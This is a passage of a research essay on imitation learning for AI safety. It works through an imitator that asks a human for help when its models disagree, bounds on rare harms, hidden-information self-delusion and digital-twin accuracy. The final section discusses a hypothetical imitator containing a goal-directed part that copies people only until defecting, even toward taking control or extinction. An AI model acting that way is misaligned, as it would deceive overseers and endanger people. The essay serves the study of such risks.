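This result requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, a candidate that matches that behaviour exactly, and a policy that uses one rule throughout a run instead of a separate rule for each step. Our nurse, who gives a dose seven times in ten after a grimace, does not meet the first condition. For demonstrators like her, the extra cost may fall only in proportion to 1/√n. If R also grows with T, the number of runs required still grows with T², and Foster and colleagues prove that interactive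 correction can't avoid this in general.

In their experiments, models trained to imitate a simulated walking robot and a player of the Atari game Beamrider did not get worse as the task got longer. Models trained to close sequences of brackets did get worse, because longer sequences require a more complicated policy.

Later papers examine what happens when the other conditions fail. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) consider a learner with no candidate policy that matches the demonstrator. They compare policies using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions over whole runs. If the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator is 0.0001, the usual objective can select a policy whose squared distance is roughly T times as large for a run of T steps, or 0.01 for 100 steps. Any objective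 that adds up a separate score for each step has this weakness. One method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

Human demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a random slip replaces the demonstrator's intended action with probability η at each step, and that the designer wants a copy without the slips. If η is 0.05, only about one in 170 recorded runs of 100 steps contains no slip. The number of recorded runs a learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, at a similar rate. If the learner can ask the same unreliable demonstrator about situations it reaches itself, the number grows only with the square of the length. In a test on adding up 31 numbers, the interactive method did far better than copying when a fifth of the demonstrator's steps contained slips, and about equally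 well when there were none.

The main analysis assumes that the learner knows how often slips occur and what they look like. If a person makes the slips, knowing this would require a theory of human mistakes, which Christiano thought nobody had.

### Steering instead of typing

A program can press exactly the key that a person would, but it can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that it settles down by itself after a push.

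The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the experts badly. Any simple policy that imitates well on the recorded data destabilizes one of the two systems, and its small errors then multiply.

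Robot designers often reduce the problem by "action chunking", in which the robot commits to several actions before looking again. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors over H steps can grow by a factor of 2ᴴ without chunks, but by only about (k+1)^(H/k) with accurate chunks of k actions. Over 20 steps with chunks of five, that is a factor of 1,296 instead of about a million. A policy that chooses each action from an older observation gets the same improvement, so the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states, not from committing to several actions at once.

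These are worst cases. In the robot experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error strongly affected the best chunk length only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low prediction error on recorded data does not guarantee success at the task, and recommends trials of the whole task.

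### The patient with a bandaged face

Human latent variables matter again when the situation changes. Of the two predictors of the nurse's behaviour, one has a variable for her belief that the patient is in pain, and the other has a variable for whether she notices a grimace. They gave the same probabilities for every visit in the record. Now a patient arrives with a bandaged face, groaning.

If the first predictor has learned elsewhere that people in pain groan, it might assign probability 0.95 to her believing the patient is in pain. It then predicts a dose with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. There is no grimace, so the other predictor predicts the routine dose with probability 0.3.

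The training objective still doesn't include pain, but this patient's treatment now depends on which variable the copy contains. Plain imitation therefore fails the new-situations test. The designer could look inside the copy to check that it contains the right variable, but that is the pointers problem again. The designer could instead find out what the nurse does with such a patient.

Foster and colleagues construct a similar case, in which two candidate policies differ clearly only in a state that the expert never visits. Records of the expert's behavior are little help in telling the policies apart. DAgger is little help either, because its copies also never visit that state. An algorithm that deliberately visits the state learns almost immediately which expert it is copying. On the ward, a designer could do this by bandaging a volunteer's face and asking the nurse what she would do.

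This works only for situations that somebody thinks of in advance. Compounding errors also produce situations that nobody anticipated. Outside disturbances and errors in the model of the system can take an agent away from its training data too, even if it imitates the expert perfectly (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*). An imitator that could detect unfamiliar situations for itself would not depend on the designer to foresee them.

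### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator of this kind. Earlier guarantees assumed a task that restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Theirs covers a single life with no resets, and the imitator goes on learning throughout it. At each step it does the following:

1. It weighs its models of the demonstrator. Each model starts with a prior weight. The imitator multiplies this by the probability that the model gave to each action the demonstrator chose, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
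2. It selects a top set. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives. It takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action. Her choice becomes new evidence about the models.

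The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence, so a run of strange actions can't make further strange actions seem more likely, the way it did with the silent teacher.

Suppose the top set consists of the two predictors of the nurse, with equal weight. For the bandaged patient, the lowest probability that either predictor assigns to a dose is 0.3, and the lowest for no dose is 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. The imitator therefore gives a dose unaided with probability 0.3, withholds it unaided with probability 0.14, and calls the nurse with probability 0.56. The predictors agree about patients with uncovered faces, so the imitator never calls the nurse for them.

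If the nurse gives a dose the first five times the imitator calls about such patients, the predictor based on grimaces falls to about 0.5 per cent of the total weight. With α = 0.01, it then drops out of the top set and the calls stop, without anyone having to look inside the predictors or say which one contains the right variable.

### What the theorems guarantee

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes an action without asking for help is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. The other models in the set can only lower the imitator's probability, so the worst a bad model can do is cause unnecessary requests for help.

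The nurse's answers to the imitator's requests for help also add to the probability of an action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times hers. Suppose the imitator asks about the bandaged patient with probability 0.56, and the nurse would withhold the dose with probability 0.14. The imitator then withholds it with probability 0.14 + 0.56 × 0.14 ≈ 0.22, which is exactly 1.56 times her probability before rounding.

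The true model has to be among the candidates from the beginning, with some prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that it then stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite even if the imitator runs forever, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero. An imitator that always asked would copy the human perfectly but save no work.

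Another theorem shows that KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the direction that matters for safety, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step tends to zero. But as we saw with rare disasters, a low average still allows a large increase in the probability of something terrible.

Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about rare events. If the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause an event within t steps, the imitator's probability of causing it falls toward zero as hers does, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

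This is because each step in a sequence of actions and observations multiplies the sequence's probability under the imitator, relative to the demonstrator, by at most 1 + θₜ. If the probabilities of asking along the sequence add up to 10, the total factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A sequence with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator would then have at most about a one-in-45,000 chance under the imitator. The same bound applies to harm that nobody observes, because the same actions and observations lead to such harm equally often whoever chose the actions. As with the quantilizer, nobody has to list the harms or define them in the AI's terms.

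The theorem assumes that the environment and the demonstrator are "fair", meaning that they respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Its guarantee is also much weaker than the example suggests, because the sum of the θₜ may be large, especially in the unusual histories that matter for rare events. As an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the resulting limit on its probability under the imitator falls only in proportion to a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability.

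### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agency with three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models of the employee, which we assume were equally likely at the start, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. At each of 32,768 steps, a request came from the first client with probability 1/4, from each of the others with probability 1/16, and otherwise from no one. A client quit if the recommendations so far fitted some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

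At step 1,000 of one run, the second client needed a restaurant. One combination of answers the imitator considered was a Michelin star and good photographs, but few vegetarian dishes and no unfamiliar specialities. Models in its top set assigned this combination probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator therefore chose it unaided with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11, although its leading model assigned it 0.22.

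Over 20 runs, no client quit, and the imitator asked the employee 487 times on average (with a spread of 53), or for about 4 per cent of the requests.

The theory explains part of this success. With these numbers, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most about one in 200 million. But the limit on asking is almost meaningless. There are 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing, so the sum of the cubed probabilities is at most

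17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

A sum of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. Since θ³ is never larger than θ, the actual sum averaged at most about 487.

This number also appears in the guarantee about rare events and weakens it in the same way. Over 32,768 steps, the guarantee can rule out an event only if its probability under the employee's policy is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), and no real disaster is that unlikely. The good results in the example are evidence about the algorithm, not about the strength of its guarantees. In that example, one of the models was exactly right and the twelve unknown probabilities could be learned separately.

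Cohen and colleagues do not know whether anyone can improve the bounds. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while at the start. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action at some step, the true model's weight nearly doubles. But if one model differs from the true model only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on, each step eliminates only one. The hypotheses from the previous section that behave normally until the first power cut also diverge late, so years of ordinary nursing would not eliminate them. This imitator would at least call the nurse when the power failed, provided the true model of her was still in the top set.

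### The price of help

The first drawback is that a person has to stay on call, because the theorem lets the probability of asking for help fall quite slowly. If it were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would keep asking at an ever lower rate, about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. If α is larger than w, the theorem gives no assurance that the true model stays in the top set, but making α ten times smaller raises the limit on asking a thousandfold. If the designer sets α at a fixed fraction of w, the limit grows as 1/w⁴. For a model that takes 100 bits to write down, with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 1/w⁴ is about 10¹²⁰. An accurate model of a nurse would surely take far more than 100 bits.

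Fairness is hard to arrange on a real ward. Doctors might double-check orders they know come from a program. The nurse might get out of practice once she sees only the patients the program refers to her, or become careless because she expects it to catch her mistakes. In each case, the imitator no longer reproduces what would have happened if she had done all the work herself.

Computing the weights is another obstacle. Half a million models were manageable because each was a list of twelve numbers. If the models are all the programs that run in linear time, the imitator is computable in principle, but no real computer could keep track of them all.

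Finally, help may come too late. In the theorems, the demonstrator chooses the action at the same step when the imitator asks. A nurse three floors away can't do that for a patient who has stopped breathing. The imitator also asks only when its models predict different actions from her, whatever the stakes. All its models might predict routine care during the last hour in which anyone could prevent a crisis, then differ once the crisis has begun. If the true model is among them, the nurse would also have given routine care, so the imitator has done neither better nor worse than she would have.

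### Cheaper ways to ask

Practical systems replace the full set of weighted models with something smaller. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, who train several networks and have the imitator defer to the person when the networks disagree enough. Another group observed that, in many settings, people find it more convenient to answer several questions in a row than at separate times. Their system starts asking when its estimated error exceeds one threshold and stops when the error falls below a lower one, so it asks more questions in total but in fewer sessions.

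Whether interaction is worthwhile depends on how much effort each answer takes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure the expert's effort by individual answers instead of whole runs. Their algorithm lets the current copy act, picks one situation at random from the run, asks the expert about it and updates the copy. For a deterministic expert, their guarantee is better than the one for plain copying if a live answer takes much less than R/u times the effort of a recorded decision, where u is again the loss from repairing a mistake. With R = 100 and u = 5, that ratio is 20.

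They tested this on four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several of them, the interactive copy matched or beat a plain copy while using half as many of the expert's decisions. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was a trained neural network that could answer at any time, so the results are better evidence of how many questions the copy needs to ask than of how hard it is to get answers. Gahlawat and colleagues warn that in safety-critical systems, constant access to an expert is often too expensive or impossible.

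Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is because an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent disaster, and the agent's experience may not reveal which. However, when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of asking and the excess risk of catastrophe can shrink to zero. Any finite set of candidate policies is such a class.

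*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds the aim of doing a task well. The agent measures how similar its situation is to earlier ones, relies on what it learned from close matches, and asks for help when there are none, so it never needs to see the same situation twice. Over time its performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less and less often. The guaranteed improvement is slow, though, when situations have many features. With ten features, the bound on average loss per decision shrinks as T^(−1/22), where T is the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four million times as many decisions.

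This method avoids a posterior over models of the mentor, but the designer has to supply a measure of similarity that reflects whatever the mentor responds to. If the measure includes heart rate and blood pressure but not groaning, the bandaged patient may look like hundreds of comfortable ones, and the agent won't ask for help. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can fail in the same way. If its models leave out groaning, they would all predict routine care for this patient, and the imitator would provide it without calling the nurse.

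## Can a learner's hypotheses include an accurate model of a person?

The guarantee for the imitator that calls the nurse when its models disagree holds only if one of those models matches her exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible", because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

A learner's hypotheses may not include an accurate model of a person. People may be too complex for any model the learner can run. They may use computers, or react to the learner, so that each would have to model the other. They may also act on information the learner never receives.

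### What the guarantee loses

If the true model is missing, its prior weight w is zero and the bounds rule nothing out.

The travel agency example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the employee asks for a Michelin star half the time, but the imitator has only two models of her, which put the probability at 1/3 and 2/3. While both models are in its top set, the imitator requests a star unaided with probability 1/3, leaves it out unaided with probability 1/3, and otherwise asks her. This is safe, since she does each half the time, more often than the imitator does it unaided.

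Each time she answers, one model's weight doubles relative to the other's. She gives both answers equally often, so the lead moves back and forth at random. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in the original experiment, a model drops out of the top set once it is 47 answers behind, which takes 47² = 2,209 of her answers on average. With only one model left, no disagreement is possible, so the imitator never asks her again and never gets the evidence that would correct it. If the 2/3 model is the one left, the imitator is (4/3)³⁰, or about 5,600, times as likely as she is to produce a run of thirty stars.

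Cohen and colleagues did not analyse approximate models, but they think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause certain bad events if the best available model rarely causes them. That would help only if the best model is accurate about rare events, which are the hardest to learn from a record.

### When people are too complex

A practical learner can usually consider only hypotheses that it has enough computing power to simulate, as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and an accurate model of a human brain may not be one of them. In that case, the learner can at best find the closest hypothesis available.

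Rohatgi and colleagues measure closeness by the Hellinger distance D between two distributions P and Q over whole runs, where D² = Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))². If every run gets a score between 0 and 1, the copy's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's. In the earlier example, the usual objective let D² grow from 0.0001 to 0.01 over 100 steps, so this bound grows from 0.01 to 0.1. At 10,000 steps the bound reaches 1, which is the full range of scores, so it no longer guarantees anything.

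The usual objective can also fail completely. Suppose the nurse sings to a patient once in 10,000 decisions. One candidate copies her perfectly except that it gives singing a probability of zero, and another chooses every action at random. Once the record contains a song, the first candidate's total log-probability is minus infinity, so the random one scores higher.

Rohatgi and colleagues prevent this kind of failure by smoothing the objective, which limits the growth to roughly a factor of T for runs of T steps. But their smoothing uses the demonstrator's exact probabilities at each step. A developer has these when training one language model to copy another, but nobody has them for a human demonstrator such as a nurse.

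The records contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator, an impractical method, avoids it by comparing whole runs and looking for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. Rohatgi and colleagues also study a simple class of models in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines the probability of each next token. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that every efficient algorithm for this class has a factor that grows faster than any power of log T.

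More computation can still reduce the factor. If there are only two possible tokens, then for any fixed K, a polynomial-time algorithm can lower it to about T/K. With T = 100 steps and K = 10, the factor would be 10 instead of 100, and the possible loss in the example would fall from 0.1 to about 0.03.

A learner might also predict some of a person's behaviour well without a model of all of it. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that considers all programs and favours short ones. Kosoy cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of it learns to predict a regular part of a sequence even if no program could generate the whole. Such a learner could discover that the nurse always checks the patient's name, even if it could not model the rest of her behaviour. The result covers only parts that follow a fixed rule. In 2023, Kosoy listed extending it to random behaviour, such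 as giving a dose seven times in ten, as an open problem.

### People who use computers or react to the imitator

Suppose a doctor runs a diagnostic program for an hour before each decision, and the imitator has one second. No hypothesis the imitator can evaluate in that time reproduces what the program does. The designer can avoid this problem by recording the program's output as an observation, or by letting the imitator run the same program. Either way, the designer has to know in advance which tools the doctor will use.

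Reactions to the imitator are harder to deal with. Suppose the nurse dislikes being predictable and sees the imitator's forecast of whether she will give a dose. She gives the dose if the forecast is below 0.5 and withholds it if the forecast is above 0.5. Every forecast except 0.5 is then wrong, and 0.5 is right only if she tosses a coin when she sees it.

If the nurse also tries to predict the imitator, each needs a model that contains the other. In Kosoy's version, Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, and the calculation never ends. The difficulty of making each agent's hypotheses include the other's actual policy is called the grain of truth problem.

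*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They avoid contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases, as the nurse does when she tosses a coin. Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution requires every agent to use the same one. Designers could arrange this for two AIs but not for an AI and a nurse. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, but speculates that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

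A simpler precaution is to record people before they meet the imitator and then freeze its policy. The record would not include reactions to the imitator, but it would also not include how the nurse behaves once she works next to the imitator and reads its notes.

### A test result that the imitator never sees

Hidden information causes problems even if the learner has unlimited data and computing power. Suppose a doctor treats patients for an illness with two forms. A test, positive for half the patients, shows which form a patient has. If the test is positive, she gives treatment A on 90 per cent of days and treatment B on the rest. If it is negative, she does the reverse. Patients improve on 75 per cent of days with the right treatment and on 25 per cent with the wrong one. The imitator's records contain the treatments and improvements, but not the test results.

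The doctor's choice of A is strong evidence that the test was positive, because she is nine times as likely to give A after a positive test as after a negative one. A day on A without improvement is evidence against a positive test, by a factor of three. Together, they leave odds of 3 to 1 that the test was positive. An observer predicting the doctor should reason this way, because the doctor knows the result and will mostly keep to the right treatment despite a bad day.

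Now the imitator treats a patient itself. It doesn't have the test result, so on the first day it chooses between A and B at random, and chooses A. The patient does not improve. The imitator's choice doesn't depend on the test result, but a predictor trained on the doctor's records treats that choice as if the doctor had made it. It calculates that the test was probably positive, and gives A again with probability 0.7. The table shows what happens if it gives A every day and the patient never improves.

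| Days on A without improvement | Chance of A next day if the imitator counts its own choices as evidence | Chance of A next day if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Each failure makes the imitator in the middle column more confident that the test was positive. After ten bad days, it assigns odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of a positive test, while the improvements alone would give odds of 59,049 to 1 against.

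Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the model learns from an expert who knows which is which. The model then picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

A more reliable doctor can be harder to copy, because each of her choices carries more information about the test. In the example, if she gives the wrong treatment on fewer than 25 per cent of days, the imitator's own actions add false evidence faster, on average, than the patient's progress removes it, so the false belief can last indefinitely. If she errs more often, the patient's progress eventually corrects the belief.

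Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similar thresholds in simulations with five options. On one side of a threshold, an ordinary imitator picked an option at random and repeated it, so it was right only one time in five even after 2,000 steps of feedback. A slight change in the expert's error rate or the feedback noise could move the imitator across a threshold.

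Similar mistakes occur outside medicine. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a driving program that learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is already on. The light and braking occur together in the records, which do not identify the hazard that made the driver brake.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats that guess as if an informed writer had written it, and builds on it. Ortega and colleagues note that the hidden information behind a text may include the writer's intentions and emotional state. An imitator can therefore be wrong about human latent variables even though its objective never mentions them. The effect should be small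 if the imitator's observations already make the hidden information fairly clear.

Hidden information also undermines some of the conservative imitator's guarantees. If we ignore whether the patient improved, a doctor who gave A on the first day gives it again on the second with probability 0.82. If the imitator chose A by coin toss on the first day, the doctor gives A on the second with probability 0.5. Her response to the same visible history depends on who chose the first treatment, which violates the fairness condition in the theorems about KL divergence and rare events.

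### Treating actions as choices

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the imitator's past actions as interventions, which means that they can affect what happens next but are not evidence about what was already true. Let θ be the test result, a the treatment and o the outcome. An observer of the doctor should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

An imitator that chose the treatment itself should use

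P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which is the factor of nine in the example. Each day, the imitator uses the second formula to calculate the probability of a positive test. It then samples a treatment from the distribution of what the doctor would do, averaged over the possible test results. This gives the right-hand column of the table.

Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a task with five options, in which the expert chose the best option 60 per cent of the time. They show three runs of twenty rounds for each rule. With the first rule, the imitator mostly chose a wrong option in two of the runs. With the second, it tried more options early and mostly chose the best one by the end of all three runs.

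To use the second formula, the imitator needs a model in which the test is a separate variable that influences the doctor's choice. A predictor trained only on treatments and outcomes has no such variable. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Here the reasons are the facts the doctor had, and knowing those is less than knowing what she values. But the basic imitation objective does not require the imitator to learn either one.

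During training, the doctor can supply what is missing. The imitator treats simulated patients, and at every step the doctor, who can see the test result, writes down what she would have done. The lower the probability the imitator gave her answer, the more points it loses. This resembles DAgger, which offers little benefit to an imitator that already predicts the expert perfectly. The purpose here is to correct for hidden information, which misleads even a perfect predictor.

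Ortega and colleagues did not find a general way to do this from recordings alone. If the imitator chooses A where the recorded doctor chose B, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after A. Switching to a recording that starts with A doesn't help, because that patient probably had a different test result.

Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator trained interactively can match the expert's average performance in the long run if it can eventually infer the hidden fact and recover from its early mistakes. On a hospital ward, a patient might die before the imitator infers the test result.

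The designer could also specify which observations are misleading. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate mazes. In one task, the expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the imitator had only a compass that the wind disturbed. Ordinary imitators learned to rely on the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Imitators trained with the paper's new methods ignored the compass, and averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across all the tasks. These methods rely on a diagram of which variables affect which, and nobody has such a diagram for most human behaviour.

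Douglas and colleagues remove the delusion by retraining a model on its own actions and their results. They study models that predict what an agent would do given that it succeeds, and prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy for the task. The final agent optimizes a measure of success instead of imitating people, so a safety argument based on imitation no longer applies to it.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, has since proved a guarantee for an ideal imitator that considers all computable processes and never treats its own actions as evidence. At each decision, the imitator randomly either acts or sees what the demonstrator would do. If it acts at most 90 per cent of the time, the expected total of KL(demonstrator‖imitator) over its lifetime is at most 9 · ln(1/w). For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 624 nats.

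This bound depends much less on w than the conservative imitator's bounds do. However, the divergence is measured in the direction that penalizes rare disasters only slightly. Even if the demonstrator would never give an overdose, the imitator could have a 1 per cent chance of giving one at each of about 62,000 decisions without exceeding 624 nats. The theorem also requires that the true process be among the hypotheses and that the imitator not know beforehand whether it will have to act.

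### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesian methods replace the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a set of distributions. Kosoy, who helped develop these methods, explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that they are meant for situations in which no hypothesis is exactly right. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An agent judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

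A hypothesis of this kind can be true without being complete. "She asks for a star between a third and two thirds of the time" is true of the employee, although both of the imitator's exact models of her were false. "She never books a restaurant that has closed" is also true, and it leaves the rest of her behavior open. The set can also allow for changes of mood. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each outcome comes from some distribution in the set, and that distribution can change from one outcome to the next.

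An imitator could combine such a set with the conservative rule. For the employee, it would request a star unaided with probability 1/3, leave it out unaided with probability 1/3, and ask her the rest of the time. As long as her behaviour stays within the set, the imitator never takes an action unaided more often than she would, and it never gets stuck with a wrong model. But it never stops asking her for help with a third of the requests. If the designer could narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, it would ask for help with only a tenth. But a range that is too narrow might exclude her actual behaviour, and the guarantee would fail again.

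This argument covers a fixed set that someone has chosen correctly. A learning imitator would also have to use the record to find a suitable set, and nobody appears to have proved a guarantee for that step. Kosoy's 2023 list of results includes a rule for updating beliefs and an analysis of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to agents that plan for reward.

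These results limit regret, which is roughly how much reward an agent loses by not knowing which hypothesis is true. But an imitator needs a limit on how often it does things that the person would not. Kosoy's own alignment proposal, superimitation, infers a person's goals and pursues them more effectively, so it is not imitation despite its name.

Kosoy regards quantilization as a special case of infra-Bayesianism. In the quantilization proof, Taylor considers every hidden cost whose average under the person's behaviour stays below some limit, and chooses the policy with the best guarantee over that set. The proof doesn't require realizability for hidden costs, but it still requires the person's true action probabilities.

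### How well do models predict people today?

The broadest attempt so far is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized cognitive models did in nearly every experiment.

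Critics have mostly questioned what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it contains no mechanism for how people think and could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that does not.

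In imitation, the objective is only to match behaviour, so this matters only when the situations change. The two predictors of the nurse, for example, agreed until a patient arrived with a bandaged face. Accuracy on new participants in familiar kinds of experiment is weak evidence of accuracy in new situations.

Other researchers have built "digital twins", language-model copies of particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) made copies of just over 1,000 people from interviews and surveys. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, in a data set called Twin-2K-500. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) summarizes the results:

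| Study | People copied | Accuracy on new questions | Accuracy as a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | just over 1,000 | not given in the summary | 86% |
| Twin-2K-500 | about 2,000 | 71.7% | 87.7% |

The last column allows for people sometimes answering the same question differently the second time. The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people's second answers predicted their first with about 82 per cent accuracy, so a copy with 71.7 per cent accuracy is only about 10 percentage points below that level.

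A program can score above 100 per cent on this benchmark, though, and a score of 100 per cent would not prove exact imitation. Suppose someone answers yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An exact imitator also says yes 90 per cent of the time, so it agrees with the person as often as they agree with themselves and scores 100 per cent. A program that always says yes agrees with them 90 per cent of the time and scores about 110 per cent, although it has the wrong probabilities.

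High accuracy may also come from knowing what people in general are like. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, given either text those people had written or their personality scores. In many of the tests, the models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own prior expectations, so a low average error was not evidence that they had modeled the individual. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Newer models may do better.

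*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared about 1,000 people's written responses to a prompt with those of their digital twins. People's wording was closer to their own twin's than to a random twin's, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The Twin-2K-500 copies' answers were fairly accurate on average, but the copies reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

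An imitator of people in general may be enough for some purposes. A hospital might accept a program that behaves like a typical good nurse instead of one particular nurse. The safety arguments would then apply with typical nurses as the demonstrators, provided the program gets the probabilities of their actions right.

Questionnaires are poor evidence of that, because most of their questions stand alone and a wrong answer has no consequences. They also contain too few answers to measure rare behaviour. Twin-2K-500 has about a million answers in total. If a copy made a million decisions without causing a disaster, its true rate of disasters could still be as high as three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. If the person would cause a disaster only once in a billion decisions, the copy could be 3,000 times as dangerous and still pass the test.

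## Could an accurate imitator contain a process with goals of its own?

To predict people well, a program may have to represent agents and their plans, and some researchers worry that part of the program could end up with goals of its own. That part might imitate the nurse only until something else served its goals better. If a copy of the nurse very rarely did something terrible, the act might therefore be deliberate.

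Cohen and Hutter argue against this worry in a November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper. Their basic argument is that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would accept human extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who expects it to cause extinction should explain carefully how the training would go wrong.

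A commenter on a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with its conclusion but not with this argument. The commenter objected that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history does not show what people would do if they could. The objection seems right, but it does not refute the second half of the argument. Another commenter pointed out that people often want power to be praised, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them. The first commenter was also fairly confident that most people would not choose extinction, but noted that this was an extrapolation to a situation nobody has been in.

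### What accuracy rules out

How much the argument proves depends on how accurate the imitator is, and in which situations. If the program imitates the nurse exactly, it is as likely as she is to produce any given sequence of actions, given the same observations. It might contain a part with its own goals, but that part could not change what the program does.

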